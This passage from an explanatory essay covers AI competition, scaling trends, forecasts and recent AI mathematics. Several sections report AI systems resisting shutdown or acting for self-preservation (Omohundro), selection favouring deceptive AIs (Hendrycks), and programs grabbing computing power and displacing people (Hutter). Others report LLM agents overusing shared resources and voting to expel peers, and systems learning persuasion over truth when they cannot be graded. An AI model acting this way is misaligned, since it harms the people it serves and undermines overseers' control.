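A rival gains by spending more as long as each extra unit adds more than one unit to its expected prize. The expected prize grows by *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² per extra unit, so the rival stops when this equals 1. With *n* equal rivals, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² and together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

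| Number of rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of *V* | 50% of *V* | 25% of *V* |
| 5 | 16% of *V* | 80% of *V* | 4% of *V* |
| 10 | 9% of *V* | 90% of *V* | 1% of *V* |

In the model, ten companies competing for a prize worth 100 billion dollars would together spend 90 billion to win it. This limits how much the companies keep, but not how capable their systems become. Spending the money on lawyers and sabotage wouldn't improve their systems, but if they compete by building better AI, the 90 billion dollars goes into that work, whereas a company with no rivals could win the prize for almost nothing.

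The number of rivals still matters because each developer spends less when there are ten than when there are two. If capability depends on how much a developer can put into a single system, ten rivals may build weaker systems than two would.

The model also can't rule out one system getting far ahead, because it assumes that the rivals are equal. If one of two rivals gets as much from a dollar as the other gets from nine, then by the same calculation each spends 9% of the prize. The stronger one wins nine times in ten and averages a net gain of 81% of the prize.

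### How rivals make one another better

Competition can also make systems more capable. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) imagine someone alone at a Go board who tries to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player learns the best plan, which is to put stones all along the edge, they have nothing left to learn. With an opponent, the same board gives people enough to study for thousands of years. Leibo and colleagues use "autocurriculum" to mean a series of challenges that learners create for one another.

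Competition for resources can add to the pressure on AI systems to adapt. Leibo and colleagues describe a training method in which successful groups of agents grow in number, which makes resources scarcer. Agents then have to give up behaviors that used to be good enough.

Competition also gives a system that can change itself a reason to fix flaws such as inconsistent preferences before a rival exploits them. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. A rival could charge her a small fee for each move and send her round the three cities until she had no money left.

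But competition can also keep leading back to the same strategies. In a population that mostly plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, paper does well and spreads, then scissors, then rock again, and nobody gets better at the game. Leibo and colleagues say that successful training methods avoid this by having a program play against many of its older versions, so it stays able to beat them. They think a long cultural memory kept people out of such cycles too.

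Competition may also reward traits other than intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will evolve much as living things do, because they differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and some spread more than others. He expects this to favour selfish and deceptive systems. A cheap chatbot that people find hard to stop using might spread further than a more intelligent one. Competition therefore raises capability only where the more capable system tends to win, as it probably does in fields such as chip design and computer security.

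### Hutter's society of programs

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a virtual world of intelligent programs that compete for computing power. Programs that seek more of it will tend to get more and spread, so they will soon outnumber the rest. They will use up whatever computing power exists and seek more. Hutter expects them to fight only when they gain from it. He points out that modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides, and that countries now compete mostly through trade and industry.

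In his account, the effect on intelligence depends on how much computing power there is and where it goes:

- If the total is fixed, he finds an intelligence explosion implausible, even if the programs improve their own methods.
- If extra power speeds up the programs and their surroundings equally, the programs notice no difference, though they appear faster from outside.
- If extra power goes to additional programs, each one remains limited. The society as a whole might become much more intelligent, but he says this is not certain.
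- If each program gets more power, competition pushes all of them towards AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score.

Competition makes individual programs steadily more intelligent only in the last case. Hutter gives no calculation for the first case. Even if he is right, programs could surpass people without an explosion.

He also suggests that among highly intelligent programs, a tiny advantage might decide which one survives, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race. Competition would then strongly affect which program wins but barely affect how intelligent the winner is.

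### One leader or many

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI system would leave all the others behind. Yudkowsky thought that a system able to improve itself might pull far ahead within weeks or even hours, before any rival could respond. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations, which companies would sell to each other or copy, so that they would advance at roughly the same pace.

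Hutter quotes Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thought intelligent machines might shorten the doubling time to a month or even a week. But he argued that earlier accelerations had spread through many societies without leaving one in control of the rest.

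Growth that fast would make a small lead much more valuable. If capability doubles every 15 years, a company that is a year ahead is about 5% more capable than its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the company 4,096 times as capable. For Hanson to be right, ideas would have to spread faster too. If rivals could copy everything within a month, the leader would never be more than about twice as capable as them.

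So far several companies have built systems of broadly similar ability, which fits Hanson's view better. However, Yudkowsky's prediction remains untested because it was about systems that do most of the work of improving themselves. Both men expected machines to outdo people eventually, but disagreed mainly about how many would share the lead.

### When rivals would cooperate

Two equal rivals in the contest model could each keep half the prize, instead of a quarter, by agreeing to split it without a fight. But if one keeps the agreement and spends nothing, the other can take the whole prize by spending very little, so they need some reason to trust each other.

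Copies of one AI system may have a reason to share resources. If a thousand copies all have the goal of curing malaria, it makes no difference which copy gets the chips. But if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, the copies are rivals, just as unrelated systems would be. Omohundro argues that even copies with a shared goal will usually try to preserve themselves, because each can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

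Systems with different goals can trade. If one is better at designing chips and another at running power stations, both can end up with more by specialising. But Omohundro lists trade alongside manipulation, theft and murder as ways to get what others have, and a system much stronger than its neighbours may use fewer resources by stealing than by trading. He therefore recommends giving systems cooperative goals and subjecting them to laws.

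A third possibility is that the systems merge. Two systems might expect a war to destroy half of the resources they both want, and agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning the rest. Fighting would then give the first an average of 30% of the original resources and the second 20%. If they instead merged into one system that used 60% of the resources for the first one's goal and 40% for the second's, each goal would get twice as much as it would on average from fighting. Omohundro similarly argues that a system losing a war would rather accept a change that preserved some of its goals than be destroyed.

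AI systems may be able to make deals that people can't, by rewriting their own goals to commit to a bargain. They would still need to check each other's goals, and nobody yet knows how to read these reliably from the numbers in a large neural network.

### Language models that share a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues tested whether language models could share a limited resource. In their game, GovSim, five copies of the same model catch fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit.

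If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the 50 tons left double to 100 and fishing can continue indefinitely. If each catches 12 tons, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, less than the 60 the agents would try to catch. The researchers also ran equivalent games with a pasture and a river. A model's survival rate is the share of its 15 runs in which the resource lasted 12 months.

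| Model | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% |
| Eight other models | 0% |

The main problem seems to have been poor foresight. When the researchers reminded each agent how much everyone could take before the stock shrank, the resource lasted four months longer on average. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused it by 22%. Selfishness also did harm, as the survival rate of four GPT-4o agents fell to 33.3% when a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined them.

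In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models and let the agents write laws and vote on them. Each agent needed to catch seven units of fish a round, and dropped out for good if it fell short and had no savings. Rehm counted a run as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and no agent dropped out in this way, so the percentages are not directly comparable with GovSim's.

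| Fish in the lake | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for all five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough over the whole game | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few for all five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Even the improvement in the first row could be chance, since each figure comes from only 40 runs and the difference is not statistically significant once Rehm allows for the number of comparisons. The poorest lake could sustain a catch of at most 28 units, enough for four agents but not five. The agents often proposed laws to remove a member, but nearly always rejected them if the preview named who would be removed.

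Two changes raised success in the poorest lake to 27.5%. The first gave the group a starting treasury of 100 units, and all five agents stayed in 10 of the 11 successful runs. The second let the models reason at length, and every successful run with that change involved removing members.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) shows that copies of one model don't automatically cooperate. Four copies shared a reserve of electricity. The researchers told each copy to keep its own supply going and did not let them communicate. The copies preserved the reserve when energy was plentiful but drained it when they needed more than it could replace, whether the model came from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The researchers calculated that even purely selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they had cared enough about later rounds, so draining it was a poor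 way for each copy to keep its own supply going.

Sharing can also fail because agents make decisions in the same way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) points out that agents with the same information make each choice with the same probability. If ten agents each have a 50% chance of applying for one of five places on a server, more than five apply 38% of the time, and fewer than five apply equally often. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) finds that language-model agents share a limited resource no better than people or simple programs.

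Making AI agents more sophisticated doesn't always help. According to *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), using a mixture of models and letting them learn makes overloads more common when a resource is scarce, but almost eliminates them when it is plentiful. Agents can still cooperate without instructions, and in July 2026 it emerged that hundreds of them had done so.

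### Whether rivalry would keep AI behind people

These experiments are good evidence that today's agents waste scarce resources. But for rivalry to keep AI behind people, it would have to hold AI systems back more than it holds people back. People have fought over land and food throughout their history and still moved ahead of chimpanzees. Two AI systems could likewise hold each other back and still both be far ahead of people.

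Dividing chips among many rival AI systems might delay any of them from surpassing people. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, splitting it equally among ten systems would put each about a year behind where a single system with all of it would be. The delay would be longer if growth slowed, and a war between AI systems that destroyed the world's chip factories could stop progress altogether.

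Without such a disaster, competition is more likely to affect which AI systems surpass people than whether any do. It would also give people little protection from the winners. Hutter expects that if computers kept spreading, people would soon have to compete with them for resources too, and would probably have to flee.

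## What scaling trends show

Growth in effective compute matters only if it can make AI systems more capable. Much of the confidence that it can comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of past training runs. They predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it.

### What ten times more buys

Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in 2022. They trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

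$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it is trained on. *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1 and about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. *L* is the average of these losses over all tokens.

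*E* is the lowest possible loss, because even a perfect model can't always predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra loss from using too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published values didn't fit the data. They recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a graph and fitted the formula again. This gave 1.8172 for the floor *E*, 482.01 for *A* with an exponent α of 0.3478, and 2,085.43 for *B* with an exponent β of 0.3658. One of the original researchers confirmed that the published values were wrong because their fitting program had averaged errors instead of adding them, which made it stop too early.

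Hoffmann and his colleagues also built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla and larger versions of it, with rounded figures.

| | Loss from model size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 10 times the parameters | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
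| 10 times the text | 0.082 | 0.032 | 1.931 |
| 10 times both | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 100 times both | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so using ten times as many of each takes 100 times the compute. That increase lowers the loss by about 0.09, and the next hundredfold increase lowers it by less than half as much.

A drop of 0.09 per token compounds over a passage. The larger model would give a typical 100-token passage more than 6,000 times the probability that Chinchilla gave it.

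The formula is still widely used, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes, but it is a poor guide to how much improvement is still possible. The standard error of the floor is 0.03, and the model with ten times more of everything is only 0.07 above the floor. The models in the study also had at most about 16 billion parameters, so every row of the table is an extrapolation.

### Why lower loss isn't the same as ability

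The loss is an average over all kinds of text. It can fall because a model predicts commas or the wording of weather reports better, even if its mathematics has not improved. Most tokens in a proof are routine, and the few that contain the idea barely affect the average.

Ability can also change suddenly while the loss changes slowly. Suppose a calculation has 50 steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that is 90% accurate on each step will get about 0.5% of such calculations right, and one that is 99% accurate on each step will get about 61% right. Genewein and colleagues mention research suggesting that at least some apparent leaps in ability come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring.

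The formula covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Training by trial and error can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting what people write. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages have begun to use as much computing power as the first, or more. Even so, OpenAI has proposed using the first-stage loss to monitor how fast AI is advancing, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

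### How effective compute grows

Genewein and colleagues reach their tenfold estimate by multiplying three trends from the past decade. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year. Spending on AI hardware multiplies by about 2.5 each year. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, which is like tripling the number of chips. The researchers round the product, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, down to ten.

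| What stops growing or improving | Growth per year | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.25 times | 2.9 |
| Hardware | 7.5 times | 3.4 |
| Spending | 4.5 times | 4.6 |
| Algorithms | 3.75 times | 5.2 |
| Spending and algorithms | 1.5 times | 17.0 |

If one factor stalls, a thousandfold increase takes at most about two years longer. The delay would be much longer if two stalled, and spending and algorithms could well stall together, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on expensive chips.

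The factor for algorithms is also the hardest to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing power needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. If the factor were six instead of three, effective compute would grow more than twentyfold a year.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending stopped growing, the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

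### The Epoch Capabilities Index

None of this measures how much more capable the systems become. Individual tests are a poor guide over several years, because early models score almost nothing on a hard test and later ones score almost 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one index. If models A and B take an easy test, and models B and C take a hard one, Epoch can estimate statistically how A compares with C, just as an examiner can compare pupils who sat different papers if enough pupils sat both.

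The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 about 143 in December 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about 162 in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024.

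There is no sign of a slowdown since then. OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives an AI agent several attempts at each task and fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

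METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading a horizon as the time an agent can work unattended, because agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

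METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Other recent estimates are closer to four months. A horizon of 16 hours has to double a little over three times to reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. That would take about 10 months at 89 days per doubling, 13 months at four months per doubling, and 23 months at seven.

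In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, so the result for a very capable system depends on a few failures. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR has to pay experts to spend weeks on each one.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

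The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The check could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would also affect the doubling time.

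Each doubling may also represent a different amount of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI capability has this problem, because equal gains in score do not represent equal gains in capability. The Epoch index has risen linearly since 2024, while METR's time horizons have risen exponentially, although both cover much the same models.

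### From measurable tasks to other work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program can usually check the result. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that are hard to score. METR also times people who are new to the task, so an employee who knows the project might need far less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

Another reason to expect the trend to be fastest on these tasks is that developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a program can recognise a right answer. Models therefore improve most easily on the tasks that are easiest to measure. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics and warned that it might not extend to other fields.

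Horizons in other areas can be much shorter. METR (2026) reported in January that they were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen, partly because of the models' poor vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. Horizons in different areas may still be growing at similar rates. A horizon that is 100 times shorter but doubles every four months would reach the leading area's current level in a little over two years.

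AI may have more difficulty matching people on tasks that depend on judgement. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports figures for the company's own researchers' work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in real work. OpenAI's success rates support his conclusion, because agents that fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks are far below a horizon of 16 hours.

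Naam's claim that real progress is much slower is less well supported. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had done on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. So the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time at least doubled in seven months, which is no slower than METR's original trend. Naam finds much slower growth using a success rate of 80%. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could distort both calculations.

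### What could slow progress

**Human text.** In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and his colleagues estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. This matters because making a model larger can only partly make up for a lack of text. Under the scaling law, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892, which is still worse than that of a model ten times Chinchilla's size trained on ten times the text.

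But 300 trillion tokens is more than 200 times what Chinchilla had. With that much data, the loss from limited text would be about 0.01 if the formula holds that far, so more text of the same kind would barely help. Further gains would have to come from elsewhere, and models can get worse if developers simply train them on their own output. Genewein and colleagues think it is better to give a model extra time on a problem and then train the next model on its best answers, as AlphaZero did with its games. Simulations and practice on real tasks can also provide new data. If developers can produce such data about as fast as they add computing power, the shortage would slow progress without stopping it, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether developers can.

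**Money, power and chips.** Spending cannot keep growing 2.5 times a year for long. If the world now spends 500 billion dollars a year on AI hardware, in six years it would be spending about 122 trillion, roughly the world economy's annual output. Electricity use would grow just as fast if computing per watt improved only as quickly as computing per dollar. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre's successor five years later would need nearly 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity use. Chip factories also take years to build, even if the chips can be designed quickly.

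AI companies can pay for some of this growth from what they earn, but spending will probably have to slow within several years unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year if hardware and algorithms kept improving at their present rates.

None of these limits seems close. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff, who examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026, saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold the company back in the next 12 months. But they had changed their minds about this several times during the visit and said they were not confident.

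**Grading superhuman work.** The evaluation problem that Genewein and colleagues describe is harder to solve by spending more money. To train a system by trial and error, developers need to know which attempts were better. A computer can check even a very clever proof. But if a system proposes 30-year economic policies that no economist fully understands, human raters can only reward the one that sounds best, so the system may learn to be persuasive instead of right.

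Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and people can divide a large judgement into smaller ones and have AI systems help with each. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could automate much of the work of designing tests, but METR's November result suggests that it can't yet do this well. R-Zero provides similar evidence, since its models increasingly learned from their own wrong answers when no program checked them. If nobody solves this problem, AI could become far better than people at mathematics and programming while improving much more slowly at work that only people can judge.

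### What forecasters expect

Several groups have forecast when these developments will happen. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. The AI Futures Project is a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its latest forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

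| Forecaster | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a set of tests, including a school mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 |
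| Metaculus, "general" AI | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Probably 2027 |

The Metaculus figures are from July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which its panel considered 80% likely.

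Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. The standard for AGI used here, being about as capable as a median person, is easier to meet than either of the first two milestones. The AI Futures Project's milestone requires superhuman ability, which is more than AGI requires, but only in AI research. Wording also affects the estimates, even when the meaning hardly changes. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, instead of every task, the researchers' middle estimate was 2116.

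Forecasters have tended to expect AI progress later than it came. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed had given 2060 as their middle estimate a year earlier. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

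The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions. Its members pushed their dates back after publishing *AI 2027*, then brought some of them forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo moved his date for an "automated coder", an AI system that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he now thought such a system would need an 80% time horizon of one year, not three. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would be enough, or whether any would be.

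Their November forecast relies mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is now advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would contribute this much by November. They moved their forecasts earlier, which is reasonable if METR is right. But METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

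The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Those results come mostly from tasks that a program can grade, where AI has improved fastest. The results are good evidence that the experts will be wrong about the next test, but weaker evidence that their forecasts for 2050 are wrong, because the experts' definition of AGI includes every profession that depends on judgement.

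## Where AI systems stand against people now

AI has gained most on people in mathematics, where answers are also easiest to check. In 2025 Epoch AI gave eight teams of mathematicians and exceptional students 23 problems from its FrontierMath test, with internet access and four and a half hours to solve them. The average team solved 19%, and the teams combined solved 35%.

FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The best AI scored about 5% on it when Epoch published it in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and had then solved the one problem no AI had yet solved. The problems cover so many branches of mathematics that probably no living mathematician could do as well alone. But the people who wrote the problems had already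 solved them.

### An unexpected result about prime numbers

AI systems have also proved things that nobody knew. One example concerns the Riemann zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. A complex number has two parts, so we can picture it as a point on a map. The points where the function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all these zeros lie on a single vertical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

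There are infinitely many zeros, so nobody can check them all, but mathematicians can prove that at least a certain share lie on the line. In 1989 Brian Conrey proved this for just over 40% of them. Three decades later, specialists had raised the proven share only to 41.6%.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised it to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 other agents. Two agents developed the main ideas with contributions from 13 others, 30 looked for new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

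Claude found that combining recent work by four mathematicians with a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000 gives a much better bound, though it didn't prove the hypothesis. Roughly, zeros on the line contribute positive quantities to a calculation and zeros off it contribute negative ones. The proof uses totals to work out how many of the quantities must be positive, without finding any of them.

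An example with ordinary numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose ten unknown numbers add up to 8 and their squares add up to 10. At least seven of the numbers must be positive. The positive numbers must add up to at least 8, so if there were six or fewer of them, their squares would add up to at least 8²/6 ≈ 10.7, which is more than 10.

Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, validated the proof. Conrey examined the paper on short notice, as did Dan Goldston, one of the four mathematicians whose work Claude had used. Another Anthropic employee and Claude also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the ones before.

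In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said the result seemed to supply the "new real idea" the problem needed. But he saw no way to extend the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Even a bound of 100% would not prove it, because there could still be infinitely many exceptions making up 0% of the total, as perfect squares do among the whole numbers.

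Claude therefore did better on this problem than the leading specialists had, and it chose the problem itself. It produced 31 million tokens, or about 23 million words, while working on it. A person writing 1,000 words a day would need more than 60 years to write that much.

### The Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they do. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit, although its energy stays finite.

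About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. They used roughly 130 billion tokens, about 4,000 times as many as Claude had used on the zeta function. Besides encouraging the agents, OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents to Navier-Stokes when a related problem went well, and passed the most useful ideas from one group to another.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof also relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Their own results still needed an irregular force. The agents built on this strategy and, within days, found a way to make the force smooth.

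Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was working on related equations with Alpöge. He questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts the pair had kept in one of its products. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release.

Another OpenAI model wrote the proof in Lean, and the Lean version passes the computer's check. That check covers only the statement at the top of the file, so people still have to confirm that it is the statement mathematicians care about. The 166-page written proof could also contain errors that the Lean version doesn't, which *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) discusses. In September the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided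 on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which summarises a BBC report from December, says people still had less confidence in this proof than in the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, including this one. Its rules allow an outside force, and in September it said the problem had "apparently been settled". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people think of the problem as the version without a force. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed to have solved that version too. However, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they had not released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on. Without that file, nobody else can fully check their result.

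### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary paper.

Outsiders checked this proof much more thoroughly. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people ran the code on their own computers and got the same result. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted every step. Two of them come with mathematical proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The hypothesis could remain unproved only if the experts misread a short statement or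 all the checkers failed together.

The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge says his method also proves a broader version.

Understanding the proof will take much longer. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), early reviewers say a central idea is to adapt the methods behind the Weil conjectures to ordinary whole numbers. Those conjectures, now theorems, include an analogue of the hypothesis for other number systems. Maynard says that no human yet fully understands the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), describes the proof as "found and formally verified" but expects the path to human understanding to be arduous. Its president says the institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize.

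It is harder to say what the proof shows about AI compared with people. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach by steering the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, and he admits he is not yet an expert in those parts. An excellent mathematician and an AI system together did what mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years, but neither has shown that it could have done so alone.

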